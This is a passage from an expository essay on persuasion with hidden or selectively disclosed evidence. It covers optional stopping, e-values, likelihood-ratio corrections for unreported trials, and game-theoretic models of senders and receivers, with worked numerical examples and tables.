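The gambler also can't look back and use the highest total as the e-value. If the total reaches $16 and then falls to $1, the e-value is 1. The peak can still be used as evidence, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest total ever reached. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) notes that one divided by the peak, here 1/16, can serve as a p-value.

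Anytime-valid tests are less powerful than tests with a fixed limit. In the running example, the total jumps from $16 to $64, so the gambler needs to be three successes ahead to pass $20, and the real false-positive rate is only 1.6%. De la Peña and colleagues show how a researcher can lower the threshold by committing to a maximum number of trials. If the firm gave up the option of a fourth trial, it could reject at $16 with a false-positive rate of 4%. A true claim would then pass 64% of the time, compared with 51% if the threshold stayed at $20.

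### Does the error rate depend on what the researcher reports?

The psychologist Mark Rubin disputes that undisclosed looks inflate the error rate at all. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that the relevant rate depends on which inference the researcher reports. Rubin (2023) made a similar argument about optional stopping and several other practices.

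Suppose a researcher tests a drug after 100, 200 and 300 patients and publishes only the last test, which is significant. Rubin treats these as tests of three different statistical hypotheses. If the researcher concluded that at least one of the three was false, the error rate would have to cover all three tests. But the published conclusion concerns only the third hypothesis, and it would be wrong in 5% of imagined repetitions of a 300-patient trial. Rubin thinks applying the combined rate to a single test is a fallacy. He compares publishing only the last test to testing twenty athletes for drugs and announcing the one positive result. In his view, testing the other nineteen doesn't make that result less reliable.

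Mayo had rejected this kind of reasoning in earlier work, which Rubin quotes at length. She considers the search part of the test. If searching through pure noise often produces an impressive result, getting one gives little assurance that it isn't noise. In 2022 the statistician Jelle Goeman made a different objection to an earlier article of Rubin's, that controlling the combined error rate also protects conclusions about each individual hypothesis. That is correct, since the chance of making one particular error can't exceed the chance of making at least one. But it doesn't show that a researcher who reports one conclusion needs that much protection.

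Rubin's comparison with athletes fails for optional stopping. Testing twenty athletes answers twenty separate questions, whereas three looks at a trial all concern the same drug. Optional stopping is more like testing one athlete repeatedly and announcing the first positive result. Rubin accepts that hiding null results can bias a broader conclusion, such as that the drug works, if those results are relevant evidence. A doctor reading the article wants to draw that broader conclusion, and so needs to know how often a useless drug would lead to such an article. With three equally spaced looks, this would happen about 11% of the time.

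Rubin also observes that nobody can calculate this figure if the researcher had no fixed plan for when to give up. That is a good reason to prefer likelihood ratios or e-values, which don't require the plan. The 300 patients in the published analysis include everyone counted in the earlier looks at 100 and 200 patients, so a reader who has the results for all 300 has all the data, even if the article never mentions those looks.

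### What the sender must report

The stopping rule cancels, and Ville's inequality holds, only if the receiver sees every result up to the stop. Suppose the firm continues until it has two successes and reports only those. The report appears to have a likelihood ratio of 16, which a false claim should reach at most one time in sixteen. But a firm that can leave out its failures can always produce this report, even if the claim is false, in which case it needs ten trials on average.

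## How can a favorable result persuade when failed trials can be hidden?

A receiver who cannot see failed trials can still learn from a success if something limited the sender's search. The limit may be a known number of trials, or it may be cost, because each failure makes the sender less willing to pay for another attempt.

### Correcting for a known number of trials

Suppose the receiver knows that a firm could afford three trials and would stop at its first success. When the firm reports a success, the receiver can't tell which attempt produced it and learns only that three attempts were enough to get one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.03, compared with 4 for a success in a single trial, and the posterior is 0.466, so the receiver refuses.

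If the sender can run up to n hidden trials and shows k favorable results, the likelihood ratio is:

P(at least k of n are favorable, if the claim is true) / P(at least k of n are favorable, if the claim is false)

For k = 1, this is (1 − (1 − β)ⁿ)/(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ). In the running example it gives the following posteriors.

| Trials the sender can run | One success shown | Two successes shown | Three successes shown |
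|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.873 | – |
| 3 | 0.466 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.389 | 0.618 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.324 | 0.407 | 0.571 |
| 20 | 0.302 | 0.315 | 0.351 |

One success no longer persuades when the sender can run three trials. Two successes stop persuading at eight trials, and three at twelve. The posterior in every column falls toward the prior of 0.3 as the number of available trials grows. A long enough series is almost certain to contain k successes whether or not the claim is true, so the probability of k successes approaches 1 in both cases, and the ratio of the two probabilities also approaches 1.

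This correction is milder than the one from unraveling, which treated both missing results as failures and gave 0.097, because here the firm may have run only one trial. Felgenhauer and Xu (2021) explain the difference in *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation*. If the sender fixes the number of trials in advance, the receiver can work it out and treat every missing result as a failure. If the sender decides after each result whether to continue, the receiver can predict the plan but not how many trials it led to.

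The same formula applies if the sender runs all n trials but can show only k results. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) prove for a general version of this case that the receiver's response eventually carries no information about the truth as n grows and k stays fixed. They also tested whether people make the correction in laboratory games. Senders could show one or three signals from a pool that held between that number and 50 signals, and receivers knew the size of the pool. Receivers trusted the same evidence less when it came from a larger pool, as they should, but their guesses were too optimistic in every version of the game.

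### When the sender decides how long to search

Usually nobody fixes the number of trials, n, in advance, and the sender can run another whenever they are willing to pay c. Suppose one success is enough for acceptance, which is worth V to the sender. Even if the claim is false, each trial succeeds with probability α, so another trial is worth at least αV. If c is below αV, the sender therefore keeps trying until one succeeds. A success will eventually come whether or not the claim is true, so reporting one leaves the receiver's belief at 0.3.

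In the running example, this happens when a trial costs less than 0.2V. If trials cost more, the sender eventually stops after repeated failures, because each one lowers the chance that the next trial will succeed. That chance is 38% at the start, 25.8% after one failure, 21.6% after two and 20.4% after three. A sender who pays 0.3V per trial therefore runs only one, and a success is worth its face value of 0.632, as it would be if no other trial existed. At 0.24V, the sender runs up to two trials and a success is worth 0.533. At 0.21V, the sender runs up to three and the receiver refuses.

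### Why demanding more results restores meaning

A receiver facing cheap trials can ask for more successes. The reason this helps is easiest to see with a sender who already knows whether the claim is true. Each success takes 1/β trials on average if the claim is true and 1/α if it is false, so k successes cost about kc/β or kc/α. A sender with a true claim will pay for them if kc/β is less than V. A sender with a false claim will not if kc/α is more than V. The receiver can therefore separate the two by choosing k so that:

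αV/c < k < βV/c

If a trial costs 1% of V, the required number of successes, k, must lie between 20 and 80. Suppose the receiver demands 21. A sender with a true claim needs about 26 trials, which cost 0.26V, and runs them. A sender with a false claim would need 105 trials, which cost 1.05V, and doesn't start. The receiver can therefore be sure the claim is true without knowing how many failures the sender left out. But the honest sender pays for far more evidence than a receiver who could see every trial would need.

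The window narrows as the test gets worse. If α and β are nearly equal, supporting a false claim takes hardly more trials than supporting a true one, and no number of successes separates the two.

### A sender who learns from failures

Most senders start without knowing the truth and learn about it from their own trials. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) model such a sender in *Strategic Private Experimentation*. The claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each trial gives the correct result with probability p, so β = p and α = 1 − p. The sender can run any number of trials at a cost of c each, and can hide results but not invent them. The receiver doesn't see how many trials the sender ran or how long they took, and accepts only if the posterior reaches some level above one half.

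Felgenhauer and Schulte concentrate on equilibria in which the receiver sets a standard of evidence, which is the number of favorable results needed for acceptance. For any equilibrium in which the sender sometimes persuades, there is one of this kind that is at least as good for both sides. Requiring the sender to show some failures as well would not help, because it would only exclude senders who happened to have none. There is also always an equilibrium in which the receiver assumes that the sender has hidden a failure for every success shown. Nothing can persuade such a receiver, so no sender pays for a trial.

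With a standard in place, the sender decides whether to continue based on how many more successes they need and how likely they think the claim is to be true. A success improves both. A failure makes the claim look less likely and brings the sender no closer to the standard, so after enough failures the sender quits. Senders with false claims quit more often, so the receiver can take a sender's persistence as some evidence that the claim is true.

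If the standard k is at most (1 − p)V/c, the sender never quits, even when almost certain that the claim is false, so meeting the standard proves nothing. The same lower limit applies to a sender who knows the truth. For a sender who doesn't know at the start whether the claim is true, the expected cost of searching to the end, averaged over both possibilities, is kc/(2p(1 − p)). They will therefore certainly start if k is at most 2p(1 − p)V/c. If the standard is between these two limits, the sender always starts and sometimes quits. Somewhat higher standards can also work, because the sender knows they can quit if the search goes badly.

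The same reasoning applies from a prior of 0.3. Suppose each trial in the running example costs V/8.

| Successes demanded | What the sender does | Posterior if the sender meets the standard | Chance of acceptance | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never quits | 0.300 | 0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | Quits if the first two trials fail | 0.533 | 54.0% | 73.6% |
| 3 | Quits if the first trial fails, or if it succeeds and the next three fail | 0.777 | 30.6% | 87.0% |
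| 4 | Never starts | – | 0% | 70.0% |

In the first row, the zero is the receiver's response to worthless evidence. A sender who expected it would not run any trials.

A sender who needs two successes and has one will always keep running trials until the second, because each trial has at least a 20% chance of earning a reward worth eight trials. Two reported successes therefore prove only that the first two trials did not both fail, so the posterior is 0.533, the same as for one success from a sender limited to two trials. If the receiver took the successes at face value, the posterior would be 0.873 after two and 0.965 after three.

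If these trials were public, the sender would run just one, and the receiver would decide correctly 80% of the time. A receiver who demands three successes from hidden trials does better. This demand is credible because the receiver can suspect that a sender who shows only one success is hiding failures. After a single public success, by contrast, the receiver would believe the claim with probability 0.632 and have no good reason to refuse.

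Requiring two successes and requiring three are both equilibria if both sides expect them, so the model does not predict which standard the receiver will use. Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that the sender always prefers the lower standard, and that acceptance is more often correct under the higher one. But a very high standard may leave the receiver worse off if it makes senders with true claims give up.

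### Why the same evidence is worth less from some senders

Suppose the receiver asks for two successes. The reported results are identical in the following four cases, but the posterior depends on how much acceptance is worth to the sender. If it is worth six trials, the sender quits after a single initial failure, and the posterior is 0.632. If it is worth eight, the posterior is 0.533. At nine and a half, the sender persists through two initial failures, and the posterior is 0.466. At ten or more, the sender never quits, and the posterior is 0.3.

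Felgenhauer and Schulte use this to explain why a small group of environmentalists can be more persuasive than a large company that presents the same evidence. The company has more to gain, so it would have kept looking longer for favorable results. It may therefore need to present more evidence to convince its audience to the same degree, even though neither side ever lies.

The accuracy of the trials matters too. The receiver can take one success at face value only if the sender would quit after a single failure. Starting from even odds, this requires 2p(1 − p)V to be less than c. If acceptance is worth eight trials, each trial must be right more than 93.3% of the time. If it is worth a hundred, each must be right more than 99.5% of the time. With less accurate trials, the receiver has to raise the standard, and even that can fail. When p is close to one half, the sender learns almost nothing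 from failures. The decision to continue then depends almost entirely on how many more successes the sender needs, so a sender who was willing to start will be willing to continue until the standard is met.

Even with the fairly accurate trials in the running example, no fixed standard works if a trial costs between about 0.19V and 0.216V. A sender who needs one success keeps running trials for so long that the receiver rejects the success, and a sender who needs two finds it too expensive to begin. Some fixed standard does work at costs on either side of this range.

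### When the sender can show only a few results

The receiver can demand more successes only if the sender has room to show them, and the length of a journal article and the patience of its editor limit that room. Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that if the sender can show at most N results, persuasion is impossible when c is at or below (1 − p)V/N. The sender would then keep running trials until reaching whatever number of successes the receiver required, up to N. In the running example, a report with room for three successes cannot persuade anyone if acceptance is worth at least 15c to the sender.

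One remedy is to make favorable results harder to find. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest this as a reason for scientific fields to restrict the methods they accept. A new method may be more accurate than the old one, but it also gives a researcher another way to look for the desired answer, and this can outweigh the gain in accuracy. They offer this as a possible explanation for why scientists tend to resist new methods, but the model can't show that it is the actual one.

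Another remedy is to reward both answers. Suppose an editor would publish convincing evidence either for or against a hypothesis, and the researcher only wants to be published. The researcher runs trials until one side has k results, then argues for that side. Starting from even odds with trials that are right 80% of the time, a researcher who shows two results on one side argues for the truth 89.6% of the time, and one who shows three does so 94.2% of the time. The cost of a trial doesn't change these figures, but it still determines whether the researcher starts. Cheap trials then only help, because they make it worthwhile to meet a higher standard. In the main model, cheap hidden trials do harm because the receiver rewards only one answer.

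### When the sender designs each experiment

So far, the accuracy of each trial has been fixed. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, let the sender design every experiment, run any number of them in private and reveal any selection of the outcomes. In every equilibrium that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other, the sender persuades less often than with a public experiment, and the receiver gets better information.

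Suppose the prosecutor from the first section runs his best public investigation, but can hide a finding of innocence and investigate again. That investigation never clears a guilty defendant, so after a finding of innocence he knows the defendant is innocent. A second investigation of the same kind still has a 3/7 chance of pointing to guilt. If it costs less than 3V/7, he will run it, so the judge will no longer trust a finding of guilt.

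To be believed, he needs an investigation that he would not want to repeat. Its false-positive rate times V must be no more than c. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, describes the equilibrium of the Felgenhauer and Loerke model that is best for the sender. The sender runs one experiment, which never misses a true claim and has a false-positive rate of exactly c/V, and stops whatever the outcome. Applied to the prosecutor, this gives:

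| Investigation | False-positive rate | Chance of conviction | Posterior after a guilty finding | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3/7 | 60.0% | 0.500 | 70.0% |
| Hidden, costing 0.2V | 0.20 | 44.0% | 0.682 | 86.0% |
| Hidden, costing 0.1V | 0.10 | 37.0% | 0.811 | 93.0% |
| Hidden, costing 0.01V | 0.01 | 30.7% | 0.977 | 99.3% |

The judge can see the design of any investigation whose result the prosecutor presents. If his first investigation fails and he presents the result of a less careful one, the unexpected design can lead her to suspect that he is hiding a finding of innocence, and she can acquit.

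Felgenhauer and Loerke find that the receiver's decisions improve as the sender's stakes rise, whereas in Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, higher stakes make a given set of results less convincing. The findings differ because a sender with fixed trials can respond to higher stakes only by searching for longer, while a sender who designs the experiment can choose one that is almost never wrong about a false claim. In Felgenhauer's equilibrium, every informative experiment costs the same, regardless of its accuracy. In reality, more accurate studies usually cost more, so the table probably overstates what a receiver can expect when investigations are cheap.

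Felgenhauer's own model adds a cost to the judge of checking how the prosecutor designed his investigation. When investigations are public, even a tiny cost prevents persuasion. The prosecutor's best public investigation leaves the judge no better off than no evidence, so she won't check the design. He can then run an empty investigation that always points to guilt, so she has no reason to listen. When investigations can be hidden, the judge can punish an unexpected design by assuming the worst about what else he found. This forces him to run an investigation good enough to be worth checking. In the equilibrium that is best for him, he uses the same accurate investigation as before, but after a failure he sometimes presents an empty one and hopes that she doesn't check.

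These receivers gain from hidden trials at the sender's expense, but both sides can gain if their aims are closer. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, considers a company and a regulator who would agree about a product if they knew how safe it was. When they are unsure, the regulator requires more confidence that it is safe than the company does. Hidden testing can leave both better off than testing the regulator can observe, depending on how far apart their standards are.

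### When disclosing one result means disclosing all earlier ones

Senders cannot always choose which individual results to show. If a laboratory records its trials in a bound notebook with numbered pages, for example, it cannot show page seven without also showing pages one to six, though it can still withhold page eight. Lou studies a sender who faces this rule and can design each experiment based on earlier results.

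The rule removes the problem when the choice is simply between accepting and refusing. After a finding of innocence, the prosecutor gains nothing by investigating again, because he could not show the new result without the old one. After a finding of guilt, he already has his conviction. He can therefore use his best public investigation and win 60% of the time.

The missing last pages matter when the receiver has more than two options. Suppose a regulator gives a drug limited approval at a belief of 0.5 and full approval at 0.8, and limited approval is worth 70% as much to the firm as full approval. With public experiments, the firm does best to aim for 0.5. It succeeds 60% of the time, so its average payoff is 42% of the value of full approval. If it aimed for 0.8, it would succeed 37.5% of the time and average 37.5% of that value.

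If the firm can hide the last pages of its record and further experiments are cheap, it will run another one after the record reaches 0.5. It will show a good result to get full approval, or leave out a bad one and ask for limited approval. The regulator foresees this and takes a record that stops at 0.5 as a sign that the next result was bad. The firm can therefore no longer get limited approval and has to aim for 0.8, which lowers its expected payoff from 0.42 to 0.375. Lou's general condition is that the sender must end with a belief at which they would not gain from secretly learning more.

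## What does it cost an honest sender to prove that nothing was hidden?

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, found that when the receiver cannot see how much research a sender has done, the sender does more than they would if the receiver could see this, reports all of it, and ends up strictly worse off.

Henry's sender decides once, before seeing any results, how much costly research to do. The research produces many tiny verifiable signals, and the numbers of favorable and unfavorable ones depend on the truth. The receiver sees only the signals the sender reports, then chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as a price, instead of accepting or refusing. The action the sender wants the receiver to take always differs from the receiver's own ideal by the same amount, so the sender would like to shift the receiver's belief but also benefits when the receiver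 is better informed.

### Why missing results count as failures

A receiver who knows what research costs and what the sender stands to gain can work out how much research to expect. If the receiver expects two trials and the sender reports one success, the receiver counts the missing result as a failure, so the sender gains nothing by leaving it out. This is the unraveling argument, except that the receiver has inferred the number of trials without seeing it.

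The sender can still secretly run more or fewer trials than the receiver expects. If the sender runs fewer, the receiver counts the missing results as failures, but extra trials let the sender replace failures with spare successes. The sender will run exactly the expected number only if that number is high enough to make extra trials unprofitable.

### Two trials that nobody asked for

Suppose a firm wants to sell a patent to an investor, who will pay V times the probability that the firm's claim is true. The prior and the test are the same as in the running example, each trial costs 0.12V, and the firm chooses the number of trials in advance. If the investor could watch the trials, the firm would run none, because the investor's beliefs must average to the prior and the firm would receive 0.3V on average however many it ran.

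The table gives the firm's average profit, as a fraction of V, when the investor cannot watch, counts missing results as failures, and takes any results beyond the expected number at face value.

| Trials the investor expects | Firm runs 0 | Firm runs 1 | Firm runs 2 | Firm runs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | **0.306** | 0.292 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.180 | **0.199** | 0.176 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.010 | **0.060** | 0.051 |
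| 3 | **0.007** | −0.079 | −0.067 | −0.060 |

If the investor expects no trials, the firm does best to run one in secret and show the result only if it is good. If the investor expects one, the firm would run two and show the better results. If the investor expects three, the firm gives up, since three trials cost more than the claim is worth on average. The investor's expectation is therefore correct only if it is two trials.

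The firm therefore spends 0.24V on two trials, and the investor correctly infers both results. The investor still pays 0.3V on average, so the firm keeps 0.06V instead of 0.3V. It spends 80% of its average revenue to avoid looking as if it is hiding something, and would pay up to 0.24V for a way to let the investor watch.

Finer evidence does not remove this pressure. Suppose research produces a continuous flow of results and the investor pays V times the share that are favorable. A firm that secretly does 1% more research than expected has 1% more favorable results to show, so it looks 1% better. If costs are proportional to the amount of research, the firm ends up spending all of its expected revenue on research. If costs rise with the square of the amount, it spends half.

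The firm in these examples doesn't benefit from better-informed decisions, so it does research only because the receiver is suspicious. Henry's sender would do some research even if the receiver could observe it, and suspicion leads the sender to do more.

### When the extra research is worth having

The investor's payment only moves money from one party to another, so the social cost of secrecy is the 0.24V spent on trials. The benefit of the trials depends on who else uses the results. Suppose doctors will adopt the firm's treatment if its probability of working is at least 0.5. They decide correctly 70% of the time without trials and 86.4% of the time with two. The trials are worth their cost if a correct decision is worth more than about 1.5V to society.

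A duty to disclose every result would end this research, because the investor could then believe a firm that said it had no results, and the firm would go back to running no trials. Henry concludes that mandatory disclosure can lower welfare, because the extra research it prevents can be socially beneficial. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) likewise finds that full transparency deters firms from running trials. A compulsory trial registry combined with a voluntary results database can achieve such transparency.

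In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022), the sender can choose how to gather evidence and can pay a third party to certify it. The receiver always prefers the evidence-gathering to be hidden. The next model shows that this result does not hold for every kind of sender.

### Why a company may stop testing when others can see

Research is free in Herresthal's model, and the tests concern a product already on sale. The company would withdraw the product if the evidence were bad enough, but the regulator is stricter and would withdraw it over a range of beliefs at which the company would keep selling.

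One of Herresthal's examples allows at most three tests. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 products are safe, and that a safe product passes each test with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. The regulator wants to keep a product on sale if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.8, while the company wants to keep it on sale if that probability is at least 0.25.

The probability that a product is safe starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.692 after one failure, 0.36 after two and 0.123 after three. The company would withdraw its product only after three failures. If the tests are visible, however, the regulator will withdraw it after two, whatever the result of the third test. Visible testing can therefore change the outcome only by removing a product that the company still wants to sell given the evidence so far. So the company runs no tests, and all 100 unsafe products stay on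 sale.

If the tests are hidden, the company runs all three and reports the results only if all are failures. If the company reports nothing, the regulator infers that at least one test went well, puts the probability that the product is safe at 0.948, and leaves it on sale. The company now withdraws 51 of the unsafe products, along with 7 safe ones.

Hidden testing has the opposite effect on the regulator if the company's standard is 0.5. That company would itself want to withdraw a product after two failures, so it is willing to test in public. The last column below gives each unsafe product left on sale a weight of 4 and each safe one withdrawn a weight of 1, as a standard of 0.8 implies.

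| | Unsafe products left on sale | Safe products withdrawn | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests, company's standard 0.25 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Visible tests, company's standard 0.5 | 36 | 36 | 180 |
| Hidden tests, either company | 49 | 7 | 202 |

With these numbers, both sides gain from hidden testing if the company's standard is between 0.123 and 0.36. Between 0.36 and 0.692, the company gains and the regulator loses. Below 0.123, hidden tests change nothing, because even three failures would not persuade the company. A regulator that wants more evidence should therefore allow secrecy to companies whose standards are quite far from its own and require openness from those whose standards are close. This advice is awkward because the companies that benefit from secrecy look the least trustworthy.

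In Herresthal's main model, both sides can gain from hidden testing only if the regulator would keep the product on sale without further evidence. If the regulator is already inclined to withdraw it, the company has nothing to lose by testing visibly. The gain also depends on how the regulator interprets silence. In another equilibrium, the regulator withdraws any product whose maker stays silent, and hidden testing leaves both sides no better off than visible testing.

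Herresthal also considers a regulator who sees the company's full record with some probability. When hidden testing benefits both sides, the regulator does best if it sees the record only some of the time. In the example with a standard of 0.25, the company will still run its tests as long as the regulator sees the record no more than 40% of the time. At 40%, the regulator's loss falls from 202 to 193, and the company's gain from secrecy disappears.

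Herresthal suggests that the same thing happens in academic publishing. A researcher with one publishable result may avoid a follow-up experiment that an editor would see, because a mildly disappointing outcome could get the paper rejected without changing the researcher's own mind. The researcher could run the follow-up in private and drop the paper if the outcome was bad enough.

### How the available proof shapes what an expert learns

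Honesty can leave a sender worse off even when research is free and the sender can investigate in any way they like. In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Escudé (2026) studies a sender who learns in secret and can prove only some of what they find. These limits on proof affect what the sender chooses to learn.

In Escudé's example, a claim has a prior probability of 0.25. The sender's payoff is 0 if the receiver's final belief is below 0.4, 1 if it is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and 3 if it is at least 0.8. If the investigation were public, the sender would do best with one that leaves the receiver's belief at either 0 or 0.8. The average belief must equal the prior of 0.25, so the belief would reach 0.8 with probability 0.25/0.8, or 31%, for an average payoff of 0.94.

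Now suppose that the investigation is secret and the sender's only proof is a certificate showing that their findings put the probability at 0.5 or more. If the receiver thought that a certificate meant 0.8, the sender could switch to a less demanding investigation that ended at 0 or 0.7. This would earn the certificate 36% of the time, and the receiver would never notice. The sender would have the same incentive if the receiver thought it meant 0.7, or any other level above 0.5. The incentive disappears at 0.5 because the certificate rules out anything lower. So the receiver takes the certificate to mean exactly 0.5, and the sender learns just enough to earn it.

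| What the sender can prove | Possible beliefs after investigating | Sender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 (no investigation) | 0 |
| A probability of at least 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.50 |
| At least 0.5, and also at least 0.9 | 0 or 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Only that the claim is certainly true | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |
| Their exact belief | 0 or 0.8 | 0.94 |

Whenever the sender investigates in this example, the receiver ends up knowing everything the sender has learned, as in Henry's model. But the receiver can be worse off when the sender is able to prove more. The fourth row is best for the receiver because the sender can prove only certainty, and so has to find out the whole truth. A sender who could also prove a lower probability could stop investigating after reaching it.

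The sender usually gains from being able to prove more, but not always. In another of Escudé's examples, the prior is 0.5, and the sender gets 2 if the receiver's belief is at least 0.4 and 3 if it is at least 0.8. If the sender can prove nothing, the receiver stays at 0.5 and the sender gets 2. If a certificate for a probability of at least 0.9 becomes available, a sender who says "I haven't looked into it" sounds like one who looked and failed to earn the certificate. The sender therefore has to try for it, succeeds 56% of the time, and averages 1.67, which is less than the 2 it would get if the certificate did not exist.

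These results hold only if the sender can choose any investigation, including one certain to produce a clear answer. Escudé notes that when every available test might leave the sender with nothing to show, the receiver's belief can stay above zero after the sender stays silent.

### What the receiver has to know

Henry also identifies cases in which the sender withholds evidence, and finds mandatory disclosure more attractive in them. One common reason withholding succeeds is that the receiver cannot tell whether the sender has any evidence. Shishkin (2023) gives the example of a drug whose test results have not arrived or are inconclusive when the decision is due.

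The same thing happens if the investor does not know the firm's costs. Suppose half of all firms have a laboratory and can run trials for 0.12V each, and the other half cannot run any. A silent firm may have failed or may have no laboratory, so the investor assigns its claim a probability of 0.222. A firm with a failed trial now prefers to hide it, because disclosing it would lower the probability to 0.097. Firms with laboratories run one trial instead of two. The investor's suspicion also hurts firms without laboratories, which receive 0.222V for a claim worth 0.3V although they have hidden nothing.

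The receiver also needs some idea of how much research was possible. Herresthal assumes a fixed deadline and points out that with unlimited time the company would learn the truth and its disagreement with the regulator would no longer matter. In the model of Dai and colleagues, only the sender knows the maximum number of extra experiments they can run, so the receiver has no fixed total against which to count missing results.

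Full disclosure in Henry's model also depends on the receiver reacting to every small change in the evidence. Herresthal notes that with a yes-or-no decision and a small cost per test, a sender would stop as soon as they had enough evidence to persuade the receiver. The receiver would then not learn how much research the sender had done.

Finally, the receiver has to be suspicious enough. In two of the laboratory games run by Farina and colleagues, senders could show every signal they held, so hiding bad ones was the only way to mislead. In theory, they should have withheld only the worst of the four possible signals, if any, and shown at least 78% of their evidence in one game and 73% in the other. They showed 66% and 63%. Receivers judged withheld evidence too generously, which made hiding it worthwhile. Senders were given their evidence, and both sides knew how much there was, so these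 games test whether people disclose what they have, but not whether suspicion makes them do extra research.

Some of this silence was informative, because a minority of senders withheld favorable signals when they knew that the truth was unfavorable, apparently because they did not want to deceive. Forcing everyone to disclose would remove that clue, and Farina and colleagues found in simulations that mandatory disclosure could help or harm receivers.

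An investor who ignores missing results altogether behaves like the one in the first row of the patent table. The firm runs one trial instead of two and hides the result if it is bad. The investor then pays 0.426V on average for a claim worth 0.3V.

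## Can a sender with hidden trials do as well as one who commits in advance?

If the receiver can only accept or refuse, a sender with hidden trials can win acceptance as often as one who commits to a public experiment, even when the receiver doesn't know how many trials the sender could run. The sender makes up for the hidden trials by using a stricter test. If the receiver also has a middle option, such as limited approval, the receiver's uncertainty about the number of trials can leave the sender worse off.

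Two recent models study this question. In both, the sender can run experiments for free up to a maximum that only they know, called their capacity. They can design each experiment as they like and hide any outcome, but they cannot invent one. In Arieli and Stewart's model, every experiment is private. In the model of Dai and colleagues, the sender runs one public experiment and may then run private ones. Dai and colleagues have in mind drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run more once a drug is on sale. The law requires companies to report those later trials too, but such duties are often ignored. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials that were due to report results in 2018 and 2019, of which only 40.9% did so within the one-year limit.

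### A stricter test makes up for hidden failures

Arieli and Stewart give the example of a buyer who thinks a new product is equally likely to be good or bad and will adopt it if the probability that it is good is at least 0.75. A seller who could commit to a public experiment would choose one that leaves the buyer's belief that the product is good at either 0 or 0.75. The buyer would then adopt with probability 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds.

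Now suppose the seller's experiments are hidden and the number the seller can run is random. That number is k with probability r(1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹, so it averages 1/r. The seller chooses a test that always favors a good product and favors a bad one with probability r/(r + 2). They run it as many times as they can and show one favorable result if they have one.

If r is 1/2, the seller can run two tests on average, and the false-positive rate is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. At face value, a favorable result has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the buyer's belief to 0.833. But the buyer knows that the seller may have tried several times. If the product is bad, the probability that every test fails is:

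½ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.8² + ⅛ × 0.8³ + … = 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3

A bad product therefore gets at least one favorable result a third of the time, while a good one always does. The true likelihood ratio is 3 and the posterior is 0.75, so the buyer adopts. The buyer ends up adopting all good products and a third of bad ones, which is two-thirds of the time overall, the same as with commitment.

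The sum is 2/3 for every r, because the seller uses a stricter test as the average capacity grows. A seller who can run ten tests on average uses one with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. A favorable result would then justify a belief of 0.955 if it came from the only test run, but it justifies 0.75 once hidden tests are taken into account.

The same method works for a prior of 0.3 and acceptance at 0.5. If the sender can run three trials on average, they need a test with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a power of 1. One success would raise the receiver's belief to 0.682 if it came from a single trial, but allowing for hidden trials, it raises the belief to exactly 0.5. The receiver therefore accepts 60% of the time. The test in the running example has the same false-positive rate but a power of only 0.8. One success from that test would raise the belief to only 0.480 and the receiver would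 refuse, so the sender gains a lot from being able to design the test.

When hidden trials were costly, the sender had to choose a test they would not want to repeat, so the receiver got better evidence. Here the seller repeats the test as often as possible and the buyer takes this into account, so the buyer gains nothing from the evidence.

### Why the seller doesn't switch to an easier test

The seller might be tempted by a test with a false-positive rate of 1/3, since bad products would pass it more often and one success, taken at face value, would imply a 0.75 probability that the product is good. To prevent this, the buyer has to refuse a seller who shows a result from the easier test. Refusing is reasonable because a seller who repeated that test as often as possible would get a success for half of all bad products, so a success would imply a probability of only 0.667.

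Arieli and Stewart call such a response a punishing action. The receiver must be willing to take it under some belief, and the sender must like it no better than any response they would get with commitment, whatever the truth is. If a punishing action exists and the sender can always run at least one experiment, the sender gets the commitment payoff in some equilibrium. A punishing action always exists if the sender cares only about what the receiver does. For example, if the sender only wants a sale, the punishing action is a refusal to buy.

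If the sender's preferences depend on the truth, there may be no equilibrium that gives the sender the commitment payoff. One of Arieli and Stewart's examples works like the sale of a used car whose owner would rather keep it if it is good. The owner is equally likely to be able to run one experiment or two. An owner with a spare experiment can find out whether the car is good and say nothing if it is, because a buyer's refusal does not punish the owner of a good car. No equilibrium in this example gives the owner the commitment payoff.

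The other condition matters because a sender who cannot run experiments has to stay silent. In the running example, silence leads to refusal even if the claim is true, whereas the best public experiment leads to acceptance of every true claim. If 10% of senders cannot run experiments, the highest possible chance of acceptance falls from 60% to 54%.

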